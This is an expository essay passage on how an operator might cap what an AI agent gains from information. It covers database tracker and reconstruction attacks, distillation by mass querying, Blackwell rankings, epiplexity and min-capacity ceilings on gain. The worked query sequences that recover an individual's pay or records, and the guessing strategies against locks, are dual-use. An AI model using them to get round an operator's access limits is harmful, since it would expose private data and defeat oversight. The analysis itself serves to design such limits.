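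### Two permitted totals

An agent that makes queries can also choose each question based on earlier answers. This caused a problem for people who ran statistical databases in the 1970s. They wanted researchers to be able to get totals and averages without seeing anyone's individual record, and an obvious precaution was to refuse questions about small groups.

Suppose a company has 200 employees and lets the agent ask for the total pay of any group of at least 20. The total for everyone is £9,400,000, and the total for everyone except the finance director is £9,312,000. Each answer covers a large group and reveals almost nothing about any one person, but the difference between them is the finance director's pay, £88,000.

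The company could refuse questions about very large groups too, and answer only for groups of 20 to 180. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed how to get round this. The agent picks a group of middling size, such as the 90 people in the London office, and asks for four totals:

1. everyone in London: £4,200,000
2. everyone not in London: £5,200,000
3. everyone who is in London or is the finance director: £4,200,000
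4. everyone who is not in London or is the finance director: £5,288,000

The first two totals together count every employee once. The last two count the finance director twice and everyone else once. The difference is again £88,000, and the agent didn't need to know where the finance director works. All four groups have between 90 and 111 members, so the company's rule allows every question.

The method works whenever the agent can find a group that includes at least twice the minimum number of people and leaves out at least twice the minimum. Such a group can exist only if the minimum is no more than a quarter of the database. The operator could block the method by setting the minimum above a quarter, but that would also block most of the questions that researchers want to ask. The agent can reuse the first two totals, so each further person takes two more queries. Finding the pay of all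 200 employees takes 402 queries, which is within the operator's limit of 500.

### Answers with errors in them

A database could avoid the problem of exact totals by giving slightly wrong ones. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, worked out how wrong they would have to be. In their model, each of n people has a one-bit record, such as whether they have a certain disease. The agent can ask how many people in any subset have the disease, and each answer can be off by at most E.

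Suppose first that the agent can ask about every subset and has unlimited computing power. It can then find a list of records that agrees with every answer to within E, since the true list does. Among the people this list wrongly marks as having the disease, the true count is zero and the list's count is the size of the group. Both counts are within E of the database's answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to the people wrongly marked as healthy, so the list has at most 4E errors. With 1,000 people and answers that are off by up to 10, the agent gets at least 960 records right.

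No one can ask 2^1000 questions, but Dinur and Nissim proved that far fewer are enough if the errors are smaller. When the error limit E grows more slowly than the square root of the number of records n, an agent that asks about roughly n(log n)² random subsets can, with very high probability, reconstruct almost all the records in a realistic amount of time. For 1,000 people, the square root is about 32 and the agent would need on the order of 100,000 questions, though the theorem concerns large databases and doesn't give exact figures for small ones. The agent must also be able to ask about arbitrary subsets, and every answer must be within the error limit.

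A query limit does help here. Dinur and Nissim also showed that if the agent's work is limited, errors of roughly the square root of that limit can protect the records, provided the records look random to the agent beforehand. Differential privacy, a later and more general method, combines random errors with a running total.

Even when answers are exact, the number of bits they carry limits how much of the database an agent can reconstruct. A count over 1,000 people has at most 1,001 possible values, so it carries just under 10 bits, and fifty such answers carry less than 500 bits. If each record is as unpredictable as a coin toss, the agent can't work out more than half of the 1,000 records from them. But this limit on the number of records doesn't protect any particular person. The agent needs only two of its fifty queries to find out whether the finance director has the disease.

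### When volume matters

A developer can also use queries to copy a whole system. In distillation, the developer collects a language model's answers to a very large number of prompts and trains another model to imitate them. The number of queries matters more here than it does for a single record, because a model's abilities cover many tasks and one answer usually shows only a small part of them.

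The simplest case is a table of a million random numbers. Suppose an agent gets the same reward for each entry it knows, and each query reveals one entry. Then 500 queries reveal at most 500 entries. Knowing one entry doesn't help the agent work out any other, so the number of queries gives an exact upper limit on the reward it can gain from them.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Google reported the same month that it had detected a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to copy the reasoning ability of its Gemini models.

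These are the companies' own accounts of their competitors or attackers, and they give the number of requests without measuring how much any copy improved. The largest of Anthropic's three figures is almost ninety times the smallest, but we can't infer that MiniMax gained ninety times as much as DeepSeek. Still, anyone copying a model is unlikely to send millions of prompts if a few hundred would do, so a limit on the total would probably have restricted what the senders could copy.

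How tight that limit would have to be depends on what the copying model has already learned. If the million numbers in the table all lie on a straight line, and the agent knows this, two queries reveal the whole table, just as two shares revealed the secret. A language model's outputs are more predictable than a random table but less predictable than a straight line. As with the sail problem, a developer whose model already has most of the ability may need far fewer examples than one whose model doesn't.

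The limit would also have to apply to the combined total across all accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is under 700 each on average. If Anthropic had limited every account to 500 queries, collecting the same number of exchanges would have taken 32,000 accounts instead of 24,000.

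## Looking for one weight that fits every goal

A limit that covered every account would still count each of the 16 million exchanges as one, whatever it contained. An operator might instead give each source its own weight, so that more helpful sources use up more of the budget. If the operator knows the agent's goal, the weight could be the value of information for that goal. Otherwise, the operator needs a weight that is right for every agent, whatever its goal.

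The easiest case for finding a single weight is one where the agent reasons perfectly, has a prior that the operator knows, and consults only one source. The operator then doesn't have to account for hidden abilities or combinations of files, and only the goal is unknown.

### When every goal favours the same source

Some comparisons don't depend on the goal. Suppose one inspector judges a pump's condition correctly 90% of the time and another does so 80% of the time. Anyone who has the better inspector's report can match the other's accuracy by randomly reversing the verdict one time in eight, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. So whatever an agent's goal, it can do at least as well with the better report as with the weaker one.

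Economists and statisticians call the weaker report a garbling of the stronger one, meaning that someone who sees only the stronger report could produce the weaker one with a random rule that doesn't depend on the state. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example in which a single report that is right 75% of the time is a garbling of two independent reports of that kind, because an agent can forget one of the two.

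David Blackwell proved in 1951 that one source is at least as valuable as another for every decision problem and every prior if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. This ranking is called the Blackwell order. Liang adds that if a source is at least as valuable for every decision problem under one prior that gives each state positive probability, it is at least as valuable under every prior.

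A garbling can't be better than the original. The converse can be proved by describing each source by the behaviours it makes possible, where a behaviour is how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. An agent can toss a coin to choose between two plans, so the set of possible behaviours is convex (it has no dents). If a source is not a garbling of its rival, it allows some behaviour outside the rival's set, and a flat surface separates that behaviour from the set. The surface's coefficients, used as a table of payoffs, define a goal for which the rival is worse.

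### A gauge and a mechanic

Suppose a pump has broken down because of exactly one faulty part, which is equally likely to be the motor, the seal or the valve. A pressure gauge reads "low" with probability 2/3 if the motor or the seal is at fault and 1/4 if the valve is, and otherwise reads "high". A mechanic can also inspect the pump, and will name one of the two working parts, chosen at random.

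| | No source | Gauge | Mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the fault | 0 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Chance of naming the faulty part | 12/36 | 17/36 | 18/36 |
| Chance of saying correctly whether it is the valve | 24/36 | 25/36 | 24/36 |

The mechanic always narrows the fault to two equally likely parts, so an agent that has to name the faulty one is right half the time. With the gauge, the agent does best by naming the motor after a low reading and the valve after a high one, but it is then right slightly less than half the time.

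An agent that only has to decide whether to order a new valve would do better with the gauge than with the mechanic. Without information, it answers "not the valve" and is right two thirds of the time. If the mechanic says the valve is fine, the agent keeps that answer. If the mechanic clears another part, the chance that the valve is at fault rises to one half, so changing the answer gains nothing. A high gauge reading raises that chance to 9/17, or about 53%, so changing the answer makes the agent slightly more likely to be right.

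The gauge is more useful to the agent that may order a valve, and the mechanic is more useful to the agent that has to name the part. Fixed weights that favor one source therefore misrank the two for one of the agents, and equal weights are wrong for both.

Counting only the bits about the valve doesn't solve the problem. The mechanic provides 0.25 bits about whether the valve is at fault and the gauge only 0.12, but the gauge is better for deciding.

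Blackwell's theorem implies that neither source is a garbling of the other, and we can check this directly. To fake a gauge reading from the mechanic's report, someone would have to say "low" with probability 1/4 after hearing that the motor is fine or that the seal is fine. After hearing that the valve is fine, they would have to say it with probability 13/12, which is impossible. Nobody could fake the mechanic's report from the gauge either, because the gauge behaves the same way whether the motor or the seal is at fault.

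Unranked pairs are common. Liang calls Blackwell's condition strong and says that we generally can't order sources this way.

A number can at least avoid ranking a garbled version of a source above the original. Cheng and Kim (2026), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, show how to test a smooth measure for this without comparing every pair of sources. The measure must stay the same if someone relabels the signals or splits one signal into two with the same meaning. It must also never rise when someone occasionally replaces one signal with another regardless of the state. Mutual information passes this test, but the entropy of the message fails, because a mechanic who switched at random between English and French would add a bit to each report without telling the agent anything more about the pump. Many measures pass, and they can disagree about unranked pairs such as the gauge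 and the mechanic.

### Averaging over goals

The operator could assign a probability to each goal the agent might have and score each source by its average value across those goals. This always produces a complete ranking, but the ranking depends on the probabilities.

Suppose the agent has to name the faulty part with probability w, and otherwise has to answer the question about the valve. The gauge raises the chance of success by 5/36 in the naming task and 1/36 in the valve task, so its average value is (1 + 4w)/36, while the mechanic's is 6w/36. The mechanic is worth more than the gauge if w is above one half, and less if w is below. If a correct answer about the valve is worth ten times as much as naming the faulty part, the break-even point moves to 10/11. So the operator has to decide both how likely each goal is and how much success at one is worth relative to the other.

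The economist Wang (2026) proves in *Complementary Information Sources* that a source's weighted average value over several decision problems equals its value for one bundled problem, in which the agent chooses an action for each component and receives the weighted sum of the payoffs. Here the bundled problem is a form with both questions about the pump. An average over goals is therefore the value for one particular goal, and it can misrank sources for agents with other goals.

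Averaging makes sense for a library that chooses journals for thousands of readers, because gains to some readers can outweigh a loss to another. It is much less useful to an operator who wants a ceiling for one agent. If a password is worth a million to one kind of agent in a million and nothing to the rest, its average value is 1, far below its value to the agent that wants it.

### Choosing the source after learning the goal

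An agent with a limited number of queries usually knows its goal before it decides where to send one. If it can consult either the gauge or the mechanic, it will ask the mechanic when it has to name the part and check the gauge when it has to decide about the valve. Either way, it uses one query and gets the better result for that goal.

Wang studies sets of sources of this kind, from which an agent picks one after learning its decision problem. In one example, there are three equally likely states. Source A reveals whether the state is the first, and source B reveals whether it is the third. Source C gives the result of either A or B, chosen by a coin toss, and discloses which. An agent that has to say whether the state is the first will be right 100% of the time with A, 67% with B and 83% with C. If it has to say whether the state is the third, the figures for A and B swap. Neither A nor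 B beats C for every goal, but an agent that can choose between A and B always does at least as well as it would with C.

Wang's theorem shows that if the choice between two sources is at least as good as a third source for every decision problem, then some fixed lottery over the two is at least as good as the third in the Blackwell order, provided the agent learns which source the lottery picked. A similar result holds for larger sets. Letting the agent choose its source therefore doesn't produce a new ranking that avoids Blackwell's gaps.

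Wang also gives a formula for the most an agent could lose by having one set instead of another, when payoffs run from 0 to 1. For the pump, the formula shows that an agent with the mechanic never falls more than 1/36 behind an agent with the gauge, whatever its goal or prior. The question about the valve is one of the worst cases for the mechanic. An agent with the gauge can fall as much as 1/4 behind an agent with the mechanic. This happens when the agent already knows the valve is fine and thinks the motor and the seal are equally likely to be at fault, because the gauge can't tell those two apart. A buyer who could buy only one source and didn't know the goal would have a good reason to choose the mechanic. But these figures compare the sources with each other, and don't limit what an agent could gain from either.

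### Ruling out some goals

If the operator can be sure that some goals won't arise, more pairs of sources become comparable. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2013) considered investors who fear ruin and face investments that offer no guaranteed profit. They compared sources by the price at which all such investors would refuse to buy the information, whatever investments were on offer. For a given prior, this ranks all sources by mutual information, as for Kelly's gambler.

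This is the best case for bits as a measure of value because it covers many attitudes to risk, but it doesn't describe each investor's preferences. Someone who can invest only in wheat would prefer a vague forecast of the harvest to a detailed report on copper. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano also proved that no ranking based on similar premises works for every prior.

In 1988, the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed a different restriction, to monotone decision problems. In these problems, both states and actions have an order, and higher actions become more attractive in higher states. Wang's examples include stronger treatment for more severe illness and larger investment in better projects. Lehmann's order ranks one source above another if the first is at least as good as the second for every problem of this kind.

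An example adapted from an exercise in Liang's notes shows the difference this makes. A patient's illness has four equally likely grades, from 0 to 3. A precise scan's reading is off by up to 1 grade in either direction, and a rough scan's by up to 1.5 grades, with all errors in each range equally likely. Lehmann's order ranks the precise scan higher, so every doctor who has to match the strength of treatment to the grade should prefer it. It also lets a doctor name the grade correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the rough scan.

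Blackwell's order doesn't rank the two scans. If the doctor only needs to know whether the grade is even or odd, the rough scan gives the right answer 66.7% of the time and the precise one 62.5%. A middling reading on the rough scan might fit grades 0, 1 and 2, two of which are even, while a middling reading on the precise scan fits two neighbouring grades, one even and one odd, so it doesn't help the doctor choose.

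Hardly any doctor would have this goal, so the restriction matters little in medicine. It is much less reasonable for an agent in an archive of files, because passwords have no useful order and a "higher" password doesn't call for a "higher" action.

Lehmann's order also applies only to sources whose signals line up with the states, so that a higher signal always points towards higher states. The mechanic fails this test because, whatever order we put the three parts in, one of the mechanic's possible statements clears the middle part and so points towards both higher and lower states. Even among sources that pass, the order leaves some pairs unranked. Cheng and Kim describe Lehmann's order exactly with a family of measures, all of which must agree before one source counts as better than another.

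Rankings also don't show how much a piece of information is worth. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* points out that neither a ranking for all agents nor one for a restricted class can identify which agents value a given piece of information most. An operator would need to know which agents those are to set a ceiling.

### Many reports of the same kind

Even if the better source depends on the goal when the agent gets one report, the same source can also be better for every goal when the agent gets several independent reports. Suppose the agent can have either two gauge readings or the opinions of two mechanics who choose independently which sound part to name. Half the time the mechanics name different parts, and the agent then knows the fault. One gauge reading was better than one mechanic on the question about the valve, but two mechanics give a success rate of 83%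 and two gauge readings give 78%.

The two mechanics are now better for every other goal too, because a suitable random rule can turn their two statements into an imitation of two gauge readings. So the Blackwell order ranks two mechanics' statements above two gauge readings, even though it doesn't rank a single statement against a single reading.

Moscarini and Smith (2002) showed that, broadly, an agent that can get enough independent reports prefers the source that separates the two most easily confused states faster. How many reports are enough depends on the decision problem. Mu and colleagues (2021) worked out, for two states, when one number of reports is enough for every decision problem. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work has extended the answer to any finite number of states. The condition requires one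 source to score higher on a whole range of Rényi measures, so some pairs of sources remain unranked however large the sample.

Immorlica and colleagues use this theory to compare readers who know where each report came from with readers who see only its content. Suppose 1% of a product's reviewers know whether it works and the others toss a coin. A reader who can recognise the experts needs only one of them, and will typically find one after reading about 100 reviews. A reader who sees only the verdicts needs roughly 10,000 reviews, because on average only 50.5% of the verdicts are correct.

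This is close to the worst case. If the average source is at least a distance ε from being useless, a reader without labels needs at most about 1/ε times as many reports as a reader with labels to be at least as well informed for every goal. The theorem covers questions with two possible answers and assumes that no source tends to mislead. Under those conditions, a count of documents supports a comparison that holds for every goal, though the comparison also depends on whether the documents are labelled.

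However, large samples are a poor model of most archives. An agent that finds a password doesn't need a thousand independent reports of it. If an agent consults one source once, as in the original pump problem, a ranking that appears only after two reports can be wrong for its goal.

### Every measure has a goal built in

Bits favour particular goals, even though Shannon derived his measure from conditions that don't mention payoffs. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) proved this, and Liang sets out the argument.

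A measure of uncertainty assigns a number to each belief the agent might hold, and the information in a source is the average fall in that number. Frankel and Kamenica call a measure valid if it equals the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem, meaning the value to the agent of learning the true state before acting. They prove that a measure is valid if and only if it is zero whenever the agent is certain and never rises on average when the agent learns something.

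The proof constructs the decision problem from the measure. Take a valve that is open with probability p, and suppose someone measures uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is the variance. Turned upside down, this is the curve p² − p, which bends upwards and so lies on or above all its tangent lines. Now treat each tangent line as an action. The line that touches the curve at p = a has height

−a² at p = 0 and −(1 − a)² at p = 1.

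These are the payoffs of an agent that guesses whether the state is closed (0) or open (1) by naming a number a, and loses the square of its error. Anyone who measures uncertainty by the variance is therefore measuring it for an agent with that goal.

Starting from entropy, the same construction produces the forecaster with the logarithmic penalty. The tangent lines have heights log₂(1 − a) and log₂ a, which are the scores for announcing a probability of a that the valve is open. So an operator who measures information in bits has already chosen forecasting under a logarithmic score as the goal. An operator who instead measures the chance of naming the faulty part has chosen a different goal, and neither choice is more neutral.

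Shannon's conditions single out entropy, and one of them requires successive choices to give a consistent total. That requirement suits codes and telephone lines because message lengths add up in the same way, but an agent's payoffs don't have to.

The theorem doesn't cover document counts or file sizes, because they aren't functions of what the agent believes. It also assumes an ideal reasoner, so it doesn't rule out a measure designed for learners with limited computing power.

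### Measuring learnable structure

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues proposed in 2026, is meant for such learners and doesn't refer to any task. Developers have to choose training data for language models before anyone knows all the tasks the models will face, so they would like a measure of how much reusable structure a model can learn from each data set.

The definition imagines sending a data set in two parts. The first part is a program that assigns a probability to every possible data set. The second is the actual data, in a code based on those probabilities, so that likely data take few bits. A longer program is worth sending if it shortens the coded data by more than its own extra length. Among the programs that run within a fixed time limit, let P* be the one that minimises

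|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the expected length of the coded data X. Epiplexity is the length of P*. The expected length of the coded data under P* is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to a learner with that much computing time.

For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time might be tossed 10,000 times. A program that treats the coin as fair leaves 10,000 bits to send. A program that includes the 90% figure might be 20 bits longer, but it leaves only about 4,700 bits, so the total is smaller. This program is still very short, so the record of tosses has little epiplexity and a lot of time-bounded entropy. English text has more epiplexity, because a program that predicts it well has to contain a lot about grammar, facts and how stories go.

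Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up the extra bits the network needed for each piece of data during training, compared with the finished network. If four successive pieces took 8, 6, 5 and 5 bits, and the finished network needs 5 for each, the estimate is 3 + 1 = 4 bits. The estimate is near zero for random data, because the predictions never improve, and low for very simple data, because the predictions stop improving almost at once.

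Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. A more careful method trains a "student" network on text generated by a "teacher" and measures how much their predictions differ at each step, which takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method's estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank data sets similarly.

### The evidence for epiplexity

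The cleanest tests use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of applying a rule 48 times to a random row of 64 cells. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, and the models learned it quickly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Rule 30 produces what looks like noise, and the models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and there was almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns, and the models kept improving, so epiplexity was high. The three programs that generated the data are almost equally short.

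Another experiment changed only the order of the data. Each record of a chess game listed either the moves and then the final position, or the final position and then the moves. Shannon's measure is the same for both orders. Working back from a position to the moves is harder, and the position-first records had higher epiplexity when the models had enough computing time. After further training on two new tasks, models that had started with position-first records did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

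Epiplexity may also help explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks. In a comparison of web text, chess games and small images, the text had the most epiplexity and the images the least. The images had the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact values of pixels.

Finzi and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with models of 1.3 billion parameters. In that experiment, favouring data on which the model was improving fastest had led to better results on later tasks than ordinary sampling. They found that the data selected this way also had higher estimated epiplexity.

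I find this evidence encouraging but thin. The chess experiment compared two versions of one collection and found a clear advantage on only one of two tasks, and the reanalysis compared two ways of selecting data. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, because a model may learn a lot of structure that the task doesn't need.

### A key looks like noise

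For an information budget, the more serious problem is data with low epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues give configuration files with randomly generated API keys as an example of data with negligible learnable content. This is correct by their definition, since studying one random key doesn't help anyone predict the next. But an API key is a string that a program sends to an online service to prove it has permission, so a single key can let an agent read a company's customer records or spend its money.

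Epiplexity is also a poor measure of short insights. It can't exceed the length of the data by more than a small constant, so a one-sentence hint always gets a low weight, however useful it is. The statements of broken rules that helped Claude Mythos 5 find all 21 bugs would have added very little to a budget measured in epiplexity.

The weight can even fall as the agent becomes more capable. In an experiment with the cellular automaton rule 54, models with moderate computing power had to learn many recurring patterns and how they collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the best approach was to simulate the automaton step by step. That takes a much shorter program, so the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be unusual, and think more computing power generally reveals more structure in natural data. Even so, an operator can't assume that a low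 figure for a powerful agent means a small gain.

Adding time-bounded entropy to the measure would give the key some weight. But, as with the PIN and the telephone number, a random key would then get the same weight as an equally long record of coin tosses, even though only the key opens anything.

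## Ceilings that hold for every goal, and how much they leave open

To cap what an agent can do, the operator needs a weight that never underestimates what an item is worth. The weight can overestimate some items, so it doesn't have to rank every source correctly. One such ceiling holds for every goal, and its proof takes only a few lines.

### Guessing the message

A k-bit message can multiply an agent's expected payoff by at most 2^k, provided that no payoff is negative. An agent without the message can toss k coins, treat the result as the message and do whatever it would have done with the real one. The coins match the real message with probability 1/2^k, and when they match, the agent does as well as it would have with the message. When they don't, its payoff is at least zero. Its expected payoff is therefore at least 1/2^k of what it would have been with the message.

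The argument doesn't depend on the agent's goal or prior, and it covers queries as well as files. An agent without access to a database can guess at random the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, choosing each question based on its earlier guesses, and all ten will be right one time in 1,024. Two messages of k and m bits can together multiply the agent's chance of success by at most 2^(k+m), even if each is useless without the other.

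The agent that guesses the message runs the same program as the agent that receives it, and also tosses some coins, so the ceiling holds for agents with limited computing power too. The RSA private key added nothing to a count of mutual information, but it is about a thousand bits long, so its ceiling is a factor of 2^1000.

So if we measure capability gain as a ratio, it does satisfy G(S, d) ≤ f(C(S)), where C(S) is length in bits and f(k) = 2^k. The operator can see how long a file is before the agent opens it, the lengths of separate files can be added, and the same ceiling applies to every goal. The remaining requirement is that the ceiling be low enough to exclude something.

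Without the condition on negative payoffs, the ceiling can fail. Suppose a thief has a stolen bank card with a four-digit PIN, gains £1,000 by entering the right PIN and loses £1,000 by entering a wrong one. A thief who doesn't know the PIN does best to stay at home, for a payoff of zero. Knowing it raises the payoff to £1,000, which is not a finite multiple of zero. The operator can fix this by measuring every payoff from the worst outcome. Staying at home then counts as 1,000 and entering the right PIN as 2,000, so the PIN doubles the payoff, while the ceiling allows a factor of 10,000.

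The k bits also have to include everything the agent can observe. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) describes the case of SSH, a program for controlling a distant computer, which sends each keystroke as the user types it. An eavesdropper on a wireless network can't read the encrypted keystrokes but can see when they are sent, and some pairs of keys take longer to type than others. Researchers used these timings to cut the number of passwords they had to search by a factor of at least 250, which is worth about 8 bits.

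### Attempts need a limit too

A random password meets the ceiling exactly. An agent that has to guess a 20-bit password in one try succeeds with probability 1/1,048,576, while one given the password always succeeds, so the 20 bits multiply the expected payoff by 2^20.

If the agent can keep guessing and see whether each guess worked, it needs at most 1,048,576 attempts, and about half that on average. At a thousand attempts per second, it will have the password within 18 minutes. Keeping 20 bits from this agent therefore gives very little protection unless the operator also limits attempts. If the system locks after ten wrong passwords, the agent's chance of guessing the right one is about one in 105,000.

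An agent can also make up for a missing hint with more computing if it can test its results. Suppose some 20-bit hint would lead an agent to a working exploit, and the agent can test whether an exploit works. Without the hint, it could run itself about a million times, trying a different 20-bit string each time, until one run succeeded. Each bit the operator withholds doubles the computing the agent needs, so the search may still be feasible with 20 bits withheld but would be impossible in practice with 100.

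The ceiling on the ratio still holds when the agent has several attempts, as long as it gets the same number with and without the message. Issa and colleagues prove this for guessing a secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2023) extends the result to any non-negative reward that depends on the probability the agent assigns to the right answer.

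### A tighter ceiling for unreliable sources

Counting possible messages overstates what an unreliable source can do. The pressure gauge on the broken pump has two readings, so the basic ceiling is a factor of 2. But the gauge raised the chance of naming the faulty part only from 12/36 to 17/36, a factor of 1.42. An agent that invents the reading can improve on a fair coin if it knows how the gauge behaves:

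| Faulty part | Chance of "low" | Chance of "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Seal | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Valve | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Largest in the column | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The two largest entries, 2/3 and 3/4, add up to 17/12. Suppose the agent invents "low" with probability 8/17 and "high" with probability 9/17, in the same proportion as those entries. Whichever part is faulty, the agent then invents each reading at least 12/17 as often as the gauge would give it. Acting on invented readings therefore yields at least 12/17 of the payoff from using the gauge, so the gauge can't multiply any non-negative payoff by more than 17/12.

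The same steps work for any source with a finite number of messages. For each message z, take its highest probability in any state s, add up these maxima, and take the logarithm:

min-capacity = log₂ Σ max P(z | s), with the maximum over s and the sum over z.

Min-capacity is the largest factor, expressed in bits, by which a source can raise the chance of guessing a secret in one try, over all priors. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) proved in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* that it also limits the factor by which the source can raise the expected payoff, for every prior and every non-negative payoff. Researchers call this the Miracle Theorem. An operator who has calculated min-capacity for this one guessing task therefore has a valid limit for every other goal with non-negative payoffs.

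Min-capacity never exceeds the length of the message, and it can be much lower for unreliable sources. It is 0.50 bits for the gauge and 0.58 bits for the mechanic, whose three possible statements each have a highest probability of 1/2. The mechanic has the higher ceiling, although the gauge is more useful to an agent deciding about the valve. This is consistent with the Blackwell order, which does not rank the two, because a ceiling only has to lie above the gain for each goal.

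In a later paper, Alvim and colleagues show that no lower ceiling would be valid, because for any prior that gives every state some chance, some payoff reaches min-capacity exactly. Their example is the medical test that finds 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 7% of the healthy. The column maxima are 0.90 and 0.93, so the ceiling is a factor of 1.83. The test was worth nothing to someone who only wanted to guess the diagnosis. But if a correct diagnosis of disease earns 1 and a correct diagnosis of health earns 1/124, the rewards cancel out the rarity of the disease, and the test multiplies the expected reward by exactly 1.83.

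The theorem also covers secrets that the source isn't about. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a user whose password is A, B or C, with equal probability, and who must change it to a different letter. Someone looking over the user's shoulder then glimpses one of the two letters that the new password isn't. This raises the chance of guessing the new password from 1/3 to 1/2. But if the user had the same old password on another account and left it unchanged there, the glimpsed letter is that account's password half the time, so the observer's chance of guessing it also rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Both gains are a factor of 1.5, which is the min-capacity of the glimpse, and no correlation between the two accounts could have produced a larger gain.

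The min-capacity of several sources together is at most the sum of their separate min-capacities if each source makes its errors independently. This bound fails for the ciphertext and key of the coin-toss cipher if the operator counts only what each file reveals about the message. If the operator instead treats the coin toss as part of the unknown state, each file counts as one bit and the sum is a valid upper bound. In practice, the operator is then counting the length of the files, minus any redundancy they are known to contain.

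### Why an average number of bits won't do

Mutual information is often smaller than min-capacity, so a budget based on it would allow more, but it doesn't limit the ratio. Suppose a system discloses a 40-bit secret key one time in a hundred and otherwise reveals nothing. The mutual information, which is an average, is 0.4 bits. But the chance of guessing the key rises from about one in a trillion to slightly more than 1%, a factor of about ten billion, which corresponds to the min-capacity of about 33 bits.

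*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains why the average misleads here. Shannon's measure suits a channel that people use repeatedly, where good and bad transmissions even out, but someone trying to guess a key may get only one output.

Issa and colleagues repeat an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which mutual information puts two leaks in the wrong order. Two programs each leak part of an 80-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise reveals only that they aren't all zero. The second always reveals the first 11 bits. An attacker can guess the whole secret at least one time in eight with the first program, but only about one time in 6 × 10^20 with the second. The mutual information is 10.2 bits for the first program and 11 for the second, which makes the second look slightly worse. The min-capacity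 is 77 bits for the first and 11 for the second.

Issa and colleagues prove that no fixed multiple of mutual information is always a safe ceiling. They use a source like the one that reported a valve's position correctly with probability ½ + θ. Its min-capacity is about a hundred times its mutual information when θ is 0.01 and about a thousand times when θ is 0.001, so weaker evidence needs a larger multiple.

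Min-capacity is an average in one respect, since it adds up the agent's success over all the messages the source might send. If the system disclosed the 40-bit key only one time in 2^40, the min-capacity would be one bit. That figure is right for an operator who accepts very small risks, but the agent still gets the whole key when the disclosure happens.

### The same ratio with very different stakes

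A ratio also leaves out how much the agent could achieve to begin with. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a system that stores random ten-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and reveals the password of one user chosen at random, along with the user's name. Consider two attackers:

| Aim | Chance before | Chance after | Factor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess all 1,000 passwords | 1 in 2^10,000 | 1 in 2^9,990 | 1,024 | less than 1 in 2^9,990 |
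| Guess any one password | 1 in 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.999 |

Both attackers gain ten bits by the multiplicative measure, but the first is still practically certain to fail, while the second can now log in.

Alvim and colleagues therefore also study the difference, or additive gain. This is the value of information, which an attacker would compare with the cost of an attack. But it can also mislead, because it treats a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 the same as a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001, though only the second turns a hopeless attack into a promising one.

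The operator can limit the additive gain only after fixing a payoff scale, because doubling every payoff doubles that gain but doesn't change the ratio. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no gain can exceed 1. The multiplicative ceiling improves on this only slightly. If k bits multiply the payoff by at most 2^k, then at least 1/2^k of the final payoff was available without them, so the gain is at most 1 − 1/2^k, which is 0.5 for one bit and 0.999 for ten.

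### What average bits can limit

Mutual information does limit the additive gain, for an agent that reasons perfectly and payoffs between 0 and 1. The derivation goes as follows:

1. A message z moves the agent's probabilities away from the prior. Let T(z) be half the sum of the absolute changes, which mathematicians call the total variation distance. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the move can change the expected payoff of any fixed action by at most T(z).
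2. Whatever action the agent picks after z was available beforehand, and was then worth no more than the best uninformed payoff. So the gain from z is at most T(z), and the expected gain is at most the average of T(z) over the messages.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that T(z) ≤ √(D(z)/2). Here D(z) is the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the prior, which is the sum of new probability × ln(new probability / prior probability) over the states.
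4. The average of D(z) over the messages is the mutual information I, measured in nats. (One nat is about 1.44 bits.) An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so

additive gain ≤ √(I/2).

By this formula, 0.01 bits can raise a chance of success by at most 6 percentage points, 0.1 bits by at most 19, and one bit by at most 59. At two nats, or about 2.9 bits, the ceiling reaches 100 percentage points and no longer rules anything out.

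For weak evidence, the formula is about as good as a formula based on mutual information can be. The valve source carries about 2θ² nats when θ is small, so the formula gives a ceiling of θ, which is exactly the gain for someone who has to guess the valve's position. For other sources the ceiling is too high. The source that leaks the key one time in a hundred raises the chance of guessing the key by one percentage point, while the formula gives a ceiling of 37 points.

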